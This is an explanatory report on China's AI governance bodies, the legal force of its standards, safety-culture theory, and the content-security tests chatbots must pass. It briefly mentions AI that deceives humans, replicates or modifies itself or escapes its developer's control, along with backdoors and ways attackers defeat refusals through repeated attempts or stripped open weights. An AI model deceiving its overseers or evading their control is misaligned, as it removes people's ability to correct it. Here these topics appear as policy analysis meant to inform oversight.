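# China's AI safety institutions as evidence about safety culture under authoritarian rule

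## The bodies that govern AI in China and the meaning of anquan

China governs artificial intelligence through party offices, ministries, standards committees, state research institutes and industry associations. They register chatbots before release, write technical standards, test models and collect safety promises from companies. They call most of this work *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". Some of it addresses hazards that also worry AI researchers elsewhere, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but a good deal of it concerns whether chatbots give approved answers about Taiwan. What a document from these bodies shows about how the Chinese state handles a dangerous technology depends on which one issued it and whether it is binding.

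This report uses several terms from AI research. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier risk* is the severe harm such models could cause, either through misuse in cyber, biological or chemical attacks or through loss of control. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model, anyone can download, run and modify, so regulators cannot recall copies already in circulation. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen are the best-known Chinese examples.

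### A regulator with two nameplates

China is a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party directs the government, courts, regulators and major institutions. Often a party commission sets policy and a separate ministry carries it out, but sometimes the party body and the state body are the same office under two names. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content and AI services, is such an office. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) marks it as the "same as" the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body.

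The CAC's history explains a lot about its habits. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a Stanford University study, the office began in 2011 inside the propaganda system, to clean up the internet. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave it authority over online content in 2014. A reorganisation in 2018 placed it under the party's Central Committee and outside the State Council's own system, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 extended its reach to cybersecurity, data security and privacy. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, still links it to the propaganda system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the bureaucracy from mid-2026, lists him as also directing the party commission's office and serving as a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

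The CAC issues rules and fines companies under its state name, much as a ministry would, but as a party body it avoids many of a ministry's duties. DigiChina researchers found in 2022 that the CAC published neither its budget nor the annual disclosure report that Chinese agencies must publish, and they could find no lawsuit against its central office. The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows how the CAC uses its power. In July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review two days after the company raised US$4.4 billion in New York, although the rules then in force did not appear to cover foreign share sales. Eight days later the CAC published a draft rule that did cover them. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

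### Who answers to whom

The CAC heads one of the two chains of command that matter most for AI safety. It oversees TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which drafts most of China's AI safety standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places both organisations under the CAC. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, so SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) calls it SAC/TC260, but the CAC guides its work on AI.

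The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) heads the other chain and both promotes and regulates the technology industry. Its research academy, CAICT, tests AI models and publishes reports on their risks. CAICT works closely with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), through which companies make safety commitments. MIIT also has its own AI standards committee. TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024) lists AI risk management among the committee's subjects and managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among its 41 members. MIIT's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, puts the committee's secretariat at CAICT. China therefore has two committees with a claim to write AI safety standards, one close to the content regulator and one close to industry.

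In practice, the same people and institutes appear in both. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group on AI anquan chaired by Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Companies also take part. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI applications, lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi among its drafters, alongside a CAC data centre, an MIIT institute and two large state banks.

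Two security ministries are outside both chains. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and its cybersecurity bureau enforces network security rules on companies. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and has recently taken a public interest in AI. In September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, had called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

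The laboratories and universities have expertise but very little formal power. Besides the Shanghai laboratory, they include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University, whose governance institute advises the foreign ministry. Several belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network presented abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. Scholars can still influence policy. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that generative AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) recounts that academics held round tables and published proposed amendments, companies lobbied quietly, and the final text that July reflected many of the suggestions.

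No single body in China has overall responsibility for frontier AI risk. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the institutes that know how to test advanced models have no power to give orders, and the agencies with that power lack specialists to evaluate the models. As of mid-2026, Beijing had not created a body with both the expertise and the authority. Asia Society finds much the same gap in Washington, so this fragmentation is weak evidence about authoritarian rule in particular.

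### The ladder of legal force

Chinese AI documents range from statutes to promises, and English-language coverage often treats them alike. The table lists the documents from most to least binding.

| Rung | Example | Formal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI article added in October 2025 | Binding; the AI article gives tasks to the state |
| Departmental regulation | Interim Measures for generative AI services, July 2023 | Binding on companies that serve the public |
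| Mandatory national standard (GB) | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary |
| Technical document | TC260-003, the February 2024 forerunner of that standard | None of its own |
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 and later versions | Guidance |
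| Voluntary pledge | AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | The signatories' word |

China has no general AI law, and little of its national legislation deals with AI. Under the new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, the state will support AI research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article is in a chapter on how the government supports and promotes cybersecurity, so it adds no duty for developers. Xi Jinping called for new legislation at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, and in mid-October Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still covering drafts by experts.

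Most of the binding rules on AI are therefore departmental regulations. Seven bodies signed the Interim Measures. The CAC signed first and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second. Singer and Sheehan treat this order as a measure of bureaucratic rank. The CAC's double identity makes the legal status of its rules somewhat unclear. Ministries issue "departmental rules", which are binding under China's Legislation Law, but the 2021 privacy law refers to "CAC provisions", and DigiChina could not establish whether these count as departmental rules.

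A mandatory (GB) standard gives the technical details of a regulation. For example, the CAC's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file's metadata. The GB standard specifies how to make both.

Unlike a mandatory GB standard, a recommended GB/T standard creates no legal duty, but companies often have to follow it anyway. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to complete a filing with the CAC, and officials judge the filing by TC260's documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes the procedure as it worked in 2024, when the relevant document was still TC260-003, which ranked below a GB/T standard. The company tested its model with a bank of questions on the risks in that document. Regulators then got access to the model before launch to check its performance,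 and both the provincial and the national cyberspace offices had to approve. Ignoring TC260-003 was legal, but a developer who did so would not have received permission to launch. The recommended standard that grew out of it took effect on 1 November 2025, and the filing requirement makes it just as binding in practice.

This suits the CAC. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has not hurried to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules and keeps its influence through TC260. Technical documents are quick to write and easy to revise. They can also stay purely advisory. A description published by the World Internet Conference (2026) calls TC260's May 2026 ethics guidelines a "principle-based and reference technical document". Two texts from the same committee, with the same formal status, can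 therefore have completely different effects, depending on whether an official checks a company against them.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards for generative AI, finalised in 2025, addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks. TC260's frameworks do cover weapons misuse and loss of control, but they are only guidance. This guidance can inform later standards, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding requirements faster than the United States does.

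### One word for safety and security

Chinese AI policy uses *anquan* in two senses. The word can mean preventing accidents, as in *anquan shengchan* (安全生产), the ordinary term for workplace safety, or protecting the state from its enemies, as in *guojia anquan* (国家安全), national security.

In July 2024, the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the country's domestic direction roughly every five years, issued a decision that uses *anquan* in the sense closer to accident safety. The official English text calls for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", while Concordia AI notes that translations of some earlier documents had used "security" for the same word. The decision also groups AI with natural disasters and biological hazards. This reading isn't conclusive, since the group includes cybersecurity too.

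The political sense of *anquan* appears in the recommended standard for generative AI, under which developers must guard against 31 *zhuyao anquan fengxian* (主要安全风险), or "main safety and security risks". First on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability" (China Media Project, *How China Sees AI Safety*, 2025). By this definition, a model that works as its user wants and harms nobody can still be unsafe because of what it outputs about Taiwan. Keeping a system's output within the state's political, legal and moral limits is usually called *content security*.

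Translation can hide the difference. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published TC260-003 in English as "Basic Safety Requirements", while Singer and Sheehan write "Basic Security Requirements". Someone who saw only the first title would expect a document about accidents and misuse. The document covers algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, which regulators in many countries recognise as harms, but it also sets out how a model should handle questions about China's political system and history. Anyone who counts it as an AI safety rule without reading its list of risks would mistake a censorship requirement for evidence of concern about dangerous AI.

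Translators can also err by using "security" where the Chinese means safety. A commenter on *China's Plan to Lead in AI* retranslated part of the 2017 national AI plan because the existing English version used "security" throughout. That made a proposal for an AI safety monitoring and early warning mechanism hard to notice among measures to protect state secrets. The name of WG9 is still translated both ways. Concordia AI calls it the AI Safety Working Group, while Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Security Standards Working Group. Some translators print both words, as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* does for a CAICT title.

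The ambiguity contributes to a disagreement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as Western developers do. China Media Project objects that 10 of the 17 companies behind the AIIA pledge also had input into the new standards, and infers that "AI safety" in the pledge probably carries the standards' political meaning. That is a fair inference about what the signatories knew, but they could also have meant other risks, because TC260 uses anquan for chemical weapons and for systems that escape human control as well.

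## What safety culture is and how institutions can be evidence of it

Researchers who study accidents use the term *safety culture* for the shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats a hazard when safety conflicts with its other aims. They developed the idea in nuclear power and aviation, and they disagree about how much of it an outsider can see. A Chinese AI standard that lists chemical weapons as a risk shows that its drafters have thought about them, but not what officials would do if a profitable model could help people make them.

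### From Chernobyl to a definition

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in their 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it caught on before anyone had defined it precisely. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that make safety "an overriding priority" and ensure that each safety issue gets the attention it deserves.

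Attitudes can't be seen, so the advisers proposed judging them by their visible effects. They expected every organisation to say it already behaved this way, so they added an appendix of detailed questions. One question is whether managers use a safety-related delay in starting up a reactor to show staff that safety comes first. The advisers didn't want the questions used as a yes/no checklist, because people can follow good procedures mechanically and still miss a danger.

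The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complained that the IAEA had described an ideal without saying how to reach it. In his own account, an *informed culture* is one in which the people who run a hazardous system know its current human, technical and organisational weaknesses. They depend on a *reporting culture*, in which staff report their errors and near misses. Staff will do that only in a *just culture*, which punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes. In a *flexible culture*, authority can pass in an emergency to whoever has the relevant expertise. In a *learning culture*, the organisation draws the right conclusions from the information and then makes the necessary reforms, which Reason thought was the hardest part.

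Edgar Schein (2010), in *The Three Levels of Culture*, gives a reason for caution about all such evidence. He divides culture, from the surface down, into artefacts such as buildings, organisation charts and observable behaviour, the values that members profess, and assumptions so familiar that nobody discusses them. Artefacts are easy to see but hard to interpret. Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs. Schein considers it "especially dangerous" to infer the assumptions from artefacts alone, because observers project their own reactions onto them. Later IAEA guidance uses the same three levels. Most of what foreigners can see of China's AI safety bodies, including their standards and pledges, belongs to the upper two.

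There may also be no single Chinese safety culture. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, doubts that even one organisation has a single set of assumptions about safety, since executives, engineers and operators see the risks differently. By that reasoning, the CAC's content officials and the engineers at a Shanghai laboratory could have quite different safety cultures. Schein also warns against national stereotypes that no research supports.

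### Rules, paperwork, records and promises

Safety culture is most easily confused with safety regulation, but organisations under the same rules can have very different safety records. Reason points out that airlines worldwide fly similar aircraft with similarly trained and licensed crews. Yet in 1995 a passenger's chance of being in an accident with at least one death ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best. He attributes most of this 42-fold difference to safety culture, but he offers no measurement that separates culture from money and national conditions.

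INSAG-7, a 1992 reassessment of Chernobyl by IAEA advisers, found that Soviet nuclear regulations contained many of the requirements of a safety culture but that nobody enforced them. The state had approved the reactor's basic design even though it broke many of the country's own requirements.

An organisation can also complete all its safety paperwork without changing its unsafe habits. In 2006 an accident to a British Nimrod military aircraft killed 14 people over Afghanistan. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, a document that sets out why a system is safe to operate. According to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the review, blamed a culture of "paper safety" that had displaced real safety.

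Those who worked on the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Good safety performance can therefore coexist with a poor culture for a long time, especially where accidents are rare. Conversely, a single accident does not prove bad habits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. No country has a long enough record on catastrophic harm from AI to support a comparison.

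Safety rhetoric can mislead evaluators because they often have only documents to read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for having "a strong risk culture" because its framework mentioned making risk-aware practices part of daily work. The company may work that way, but the text would have earned the same score if it didn't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors find out whether an organisation actively looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents. An auditor could do that with access to staff and internal records, but not by reading a company's pledge alone, whether the company is in China or the United States.

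### What would count for and against the claim

Chernobyl is the obvious example for the claim that authoritarian rule produces poor safety culture. IAEA advisers found a deficient culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear plants, and a regulator too weak to resist pressure for production. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led the Soviet regulator's investigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry behind the reactor was immune from outside oversight, criticism and competition, and that this bred arrogance. Some writers argue that China's political system makes AI accidents more likely for similar reasons.

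Democracies have had comparable failures, however. Kroll and colleagues recount that some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. They also describe commercial pressure leading Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in the 737 MAX, which then had a series of fatal accidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that the public came to associate both Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is in democratic Japan, with a lack of transparency and with too few people making decisions. The claim is plausible only if authoritarian rule makes bad safety cultures more common, more severe or harder to correct than they would be in a democracy with the same technology and similar commercial pressures.

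Strict hierarchy does not by itself rule out a safety culture. Several of the most reliable organisations in Reason's account were military or employed many people with a military background. Aboard a US Navy aircraft carrier, rank and standard procedures governed routine work. But when some 70 of its 90 aircraft were flying, technical expertise counted for more than rank, and senior non-commissioned officers advised commanders and guided lieutenants. Reason thinks the strict hierarchy made this possible, because shared habits let people coordinate without waiting for orders. A one-party state could in principle run a laboratory or testing centre this way, provided junior experts could contradict their superiors when it mattered.

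Evidence that authoritarian rule weakens safety culture would have to show that Chinese bodies hide bad results, or let growth and party goals override known hazards, more often than their foreign counterparts do. It would also have to include signs that party control is the cause. Testers who can stop a release, or employees who can safely contradict officials, would count against the claim. Finding the same weaknesses in American agencies and companies would also count against it, because commercial pressure or the novelty of the technology could then explain the weaknesses in both countries.

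Secrecy makes the evidence harder to interpret. In June 1986 the Politburo, the Soviet party's top decision-making body, reached what Steinberg calls "fairly objective" findings about Chernobyl, which stressed crude errors by the reactor's designers. Two months later, the Soviet delegation told the IAEA that the operators had caused the accident by breaking rules, some of which did not exist at the time. Leaders who mislead foreigners may therefore know the truth themselves. Secrecy inside the industry did more direct damage to safety. A reactor of the same type had an accident at Leningrad in 1975, and the Chernobyl operators never learned the cause.

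### Five questions to ask about any institution

Research on accidents suggests five questions that apply equally to a Chinese standards committee and an American laboratory. For all five, a written policy is weak evidence, much weaker than a documented case.

1. **Does safety ever override another goal?** INSAG-4 expects safety to come before production and project schedules when they conflict. In China, the kind of *anquan* also matters. A regulator that holds back a chatbot over its answers about Taiwan has put political control ahead of profit. That demonstrates its power to block a product, but reveals little about how it would treat a model that helps people make biological weapons.

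2. **Is the tester independent?** INSAG-4 wants governments to protect safety regulators from undue interference, and INSAG-7 found that the Soviet regulator did not function independently. A tester needs independence from the developer and from any ministry that promotes the industry. It also needs its own evidence. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was proof enough for the 737 MAX, where it worked under different conditions.

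3. **Are bad results published?** INSAG-4 asks whether regulators routinely publish reports on important safety problems. A tester that names only the models that passed gives developers good publicity but doesn't help users or rival developers to avoid the failures. Confidential reports to the whole industry would be a partial substitute, since other developers could at least check for the same fault.

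4. **Does a bad result have consequences?** In 1983, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that the emergency rods in Chernobyl-type reactors could briefly speed up the reaction they were meant to stop. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but he never did. The plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended either. INSAG-7 concluded that this effect probably contributed decisively to the disaster three years later.

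5. **Can insiders report problems without punishment?** American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. If they do so within 10 days, the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000. The experts Reason cites warn that a single punished reporter could stop the flow. Schein suggests a quick test of any group's norms, which is to see what behaviour it punishes immediately.

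Even five good answers would leave some doubt. Reason cites a Swedish study in which a new reporting scheme led workers to make more suggestions but did not significantly reduce accidents. He also thought that anyone convinced that their organisation had a good safety culture was almost certainly mistaken.

### Four reasons to build an AI safety body

A party-state could create an AI safety institution for several reasons, and at least four would explain much of what China has built.

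The first is concern about severe risk. Officials may believe that frontier AI could escape human control or help terrorists make weapons, and want to prevent this. We would then expect them to test for those dangers, give the testers good access to unreleased models and accept some loss of revenue when a test goes badly. They might still keep the results secret, particularly any that described how to misuse a model.

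The party may instead mainly want to protect its own rule. It would then care most about political content and any capability that might help its opponents. Either this motive or concern about catastrophe could lead it to impose strict, binding tests and delay products, so what the tests cover is better evidence of its motive than how strict they are. Coverage won't always distinguish the two motives, because a cyberattack on the power grid would threaten both the public and the party.

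A state may also want international standing. An AI safety association lets China send a representative to meetings of foreign safety institutes, and a framework in English shows that China takes part in the debate. Evidence of this kind can mislead, as the Soviet delegation's false report to the IAEA did. Steinberg didn't know why the delegation gave a false account, but he assumed that the nuclear ministry had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation. If standing is the main motive, institutions will probably be most active in front of foreign audiences and publicise their successes.

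Finally, China may be imitating the countries and companies that lead in AI. A developer that is catching up copies its rivals' model designs and product features, and may copy their safety frameworks too. Officials may similarly decide that a major AI power ought to have an AI safety institute. Both can do this sincerely. Imitation would lead Chinese institutions to adopt risk categories and testing methods soon after they appeared abroad, but rarely to accept a delay that let competitors pull further ahead.

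These motives can coexist, differ between ministries and change over time. Reason argues that practising safety leads people to believe in it, and Schein describes how a leader's stated value can become a shared assumption if it keeps working. A testing centre founded to impress foreigners could later find a real danger and acquire the authority to act on it. But sincere concern doesn't guarantee a good safety culture, because officials who fear a catastrophe may still punish an engineer who brings them bad news.

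### How much one observation should count

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over its rivals. It is the probability of the observation if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by the ratio gives the updated odds.

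Suppose that one of the four reasons is the main one and that each starts with a 25% chance. The probabilities in the table, given for two observations, are illustrative and are not estimates of how China behaves.

| Main reason | The state founds an AI safety association | A binding test delays a profitable release over biological weapons risk |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about severe risk | 90% | 30% |
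| Protection of the regime | 70% | 4% |
| International standing | 95% | 1% |
| Imitation | 90% | 1% |

The association's existence is very weak evidence of concern about severe risk, because all four explanations make it likely. The probability of founding an association is 90% if concern is the main reason and averages 85% under the three rival explanations. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.06, which raises the chance that concern is the main reason from 25% to only 26%.

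The delayed release is much more informative. It was fairly unlikely even if concern was the explanation, but far less likely under the rival explanations, where its average probability is 2%. The resulting ratio of 15 raises the odds in favour of concern from 1:3 to 5:1, or about 83%.

Many pieces of weak evidence don't easily add up to strong evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability of a hypothesis from 25% to about 37%. China's AI safety documents aren't independent, because the same institutes and companies helped write many of them, and ten texts that repeat one committee's list of risks are closer to one observation than to ten.

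The more secretive a state is, the less we can infer about what its testers do from an absence of reported delays. With the same numbers, hearing of no delays would reduce the chance of concern from 25% to about 19% if every delay became public, but only to about 23% if one in three did.

For the claim about authoritarian rule, the ratio compares how likely the evidence is in an authoritarian state with how likely it is in a democracy that has a similar AI industry. Voluntary company pledges have a ratio close to 1, because developers in democracies sign them too. An official order to conceal a dangerous test result would have a higher ratio, but only to the extent that democratic governments are less likely to issue one.

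## Content security: what Chinese developers must do

A developer must satisfy officials that a chatbot will give acceptable answers before offering it to the Chinese public. This requirement has more legal force than any other part of China's AI regime. It also shows the party-state controlling an AI hazard that it certainly takes seriously.

### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

The CAC built the regime in three steps and reused the earlier rules each time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover the systems that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees, and require companies to file certain algorithms with the regulator. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover images, audio, video and text that AI has generated or altered, and require labels on some of it.

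The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) then extended regulation to chatbots and image generators from 15 August 2023. Article 12 refers providers to the labelling requirements in the deep synthesis rules, and Article 17 refers them to the filing requirements in the rules on recommendation algorithms.

Article 4 of the Measures sets out five duties. The first is to uphold the "core socialist values", the party's official list of 12 values, including patriotism and harmony. This duty includes a ban on content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The other four duties are to prevent discrimination, to respect intellectual property and fair competition, to respect other people's rights,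 including their health and privacy, and to make services more transparent and accurate.

Providers are legally responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate, so they can't simply blame the user who asked for it. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

### Which services must file

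The security assessment and filing requirements apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They depend on the service's possible influence on the public, regardless of the model's capabilities. A company may have to file for a mediocre public chatbot but not for a far more capable model that only its own engineers use.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures explicitly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, which leaves training and internal use outside the regime. The exemption makes sense for content control, because an answer that only engineers read can't sway public opinion, but it leaves a large gap for frontier risk. A model could evade its developer's control during training or internal testing, and a thief could steal its weights before the company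 had filed anything.

A newer rule covers part of this gap. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes ethics review measures that MIIT and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a further review by experts. Organisations normally review their own projects through these committees, but they may hire an outside centre instead. When the measures came out, CAICT and another state institute were still planning the standards for assessing the risks.

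The rules also don't clearly cover open-weight models. The Interim Measures define a provider as anyone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, and do not mention those who only publish weights for others to run. The 2025 national standard requires models that run on a user's own device to have keyword filters and safety logs. Concordia AI thinks this requirement could become relevant to some open-source models but is unclear on how it would be enforced.

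### Thirty-one risks and three question banks

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, turned the duties in Article 4 into a test. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, which take the test themselves, helped draft the successor, as did CNCERT and a police research institute.

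Both documents list the same 31 risks. The five groups correspond to the five duties in Article 4.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
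| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | None | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to physical or mental health | None | 20 |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | None | 20 |

The checks start with the training data. A developer samples each source before collecting from it and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning it contains a risk from the first four groups. After filtering, human reviewers check at least 4,000 items, and 96% of them must be clean. Automated tools check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must be clean.

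The developer also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500, so the developer decides how to distribute the rest.

It then writes three banks of questions:

- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and automated tools do the same. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
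- The second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- The third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more.

The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a chatbot has to give acceptable answers to such questions, so a developer can't make it refuse everything political. Counting refusals will therefore underestimate political control in Chinese models, because it misses fluent answers that repeat the official position.

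The 90% mark is in the main text of GB/T 45654-2025. The marks for refusals and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Companies still have good reason to follow the appendix because, according to Concordia AI, they have to submit their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they register.

Under TC260-003, a company could hire an outside assessor or assess itself. The managers responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the assessment's legal section had to sign an in-house report, so they had something to lose if it was false. But the company wrote its own test questions, and easy ones would raise its score. The main safeguard is that regulators test the model themselves before launch.

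A company that failed one requirement could still pass the assessment. It could explain what it had tried, describe how it planned to comply and report that it had "partially met" the requirements. The regulator decided whether that was good enough.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

A developer that tests its model on 1,000 questions from the main bank needs at least 900 clean answers, so up to 100 can contain prohibited content.

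All 100 permitted failures could be on the same few subjects, because the pass mark applies to the total and not to each risk. If all 50 of a bank's questions on separatism turned up in the sample, a model could fail every one and still score 95%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions in a bank were on separatism, a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96% and pass. Officials who tried the chatbot would probably notice, and they would be very unlikely to approve it.

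The 10% allowance applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering, on questions meant to probe the listed risks, so it doesn't measure how often the public sees banned content. Once the service is running, the company also screens what users type and employs people to monitor quality and safety. The 2024 document required providers to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard requires a limit but doesn't fix the number.

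An average failure rate is a reasonable measure for most content. The harm from insulting or inaccurate answers depends largely on how many people receive them, so halving the failure rate roughly halves the harm. The company can also correct the model afterwards. There are exceptions, since a screenshot of one forbidden answer can spread widely.

Help with a weapon is different, because one success may be enough. If a model refuses 90% of requests for a working method of making a nerve agent, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after 10 attempts and 99% after 44. Even if the model refused 99.9% of the time, someone who asked 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones, but attackers can learn from their failures and share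 the wording that works.

A test of 1,000 questions will also miss most rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, the test has about a 0.1% chance of detecting it. But if 500 million people each had one conversation with the model, the fault would appear about 500 times.

To assess this kind of danger, testers need to know the worst that a determined person could get from the model. They might give specialists weeks to extract dangerous help, or test the model with its refusals removed. The second test matters more for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's filters and train the refusals away.

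### The missing remark on long-term risks

The 2024 document did mention frontier risks in its general provisions. TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This advice came with no question bank or pass mark.

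Concordia AI found that the drafters had removed the remark from the 2024 draft of the national standard and did not restore it in the final version.

This is weak evidence that TC260 had stopped worrying about such risks. The final standard has no chapter of general provisions, so the remark may have disappeared when the document was reorganised. The standard's list of risks also follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which doesn't mention deception or self-replication. TC260 covers these dangers in its separate safety frameworks.

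Because of this omission, a company can build all three question banks without testing whether its model deceives people or tries to copy itself. A recipe for a chemical weapon might count as endangering national security or someone's health, but the company could fill those parts of the bank with other questions.

The final standard includes some technical security rules. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and prepare emergency measures for problems they find after release. These rules would help against sabotage, regardless of the political content in the rest of the standard.

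### Filing, inspections and penalties

Filing continued throughout 2026, and foreign companies had to file too. In November, Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, reported that Shanghai had six newly filed services and that Apple had completed the filing for its AI service on tablets and laptops.

A company still has obligations after filing. In a notice carried on 6 December in Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of safety". A company that offers the public an app built on someone else's filed model must still complete its own registration and security assessment.

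The police also complained about companies that buy security equipment and never use it, or announce rules and never apply them. They called this the most common false appearance of compliance. If a company can't prove that it applied a rule, inspectors may treat the rule as evidence of poor management. Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism of "paper safety" in the Nimrod case. The police complaint shows that at least one Chinese enforcement agency knows the difference between documents and practice, and is willing to say so in public. But the police examples concern data, cybersecurity and illegal content, so they don't show whether the agency would notice that a test for biological weapons risk was done only for show.

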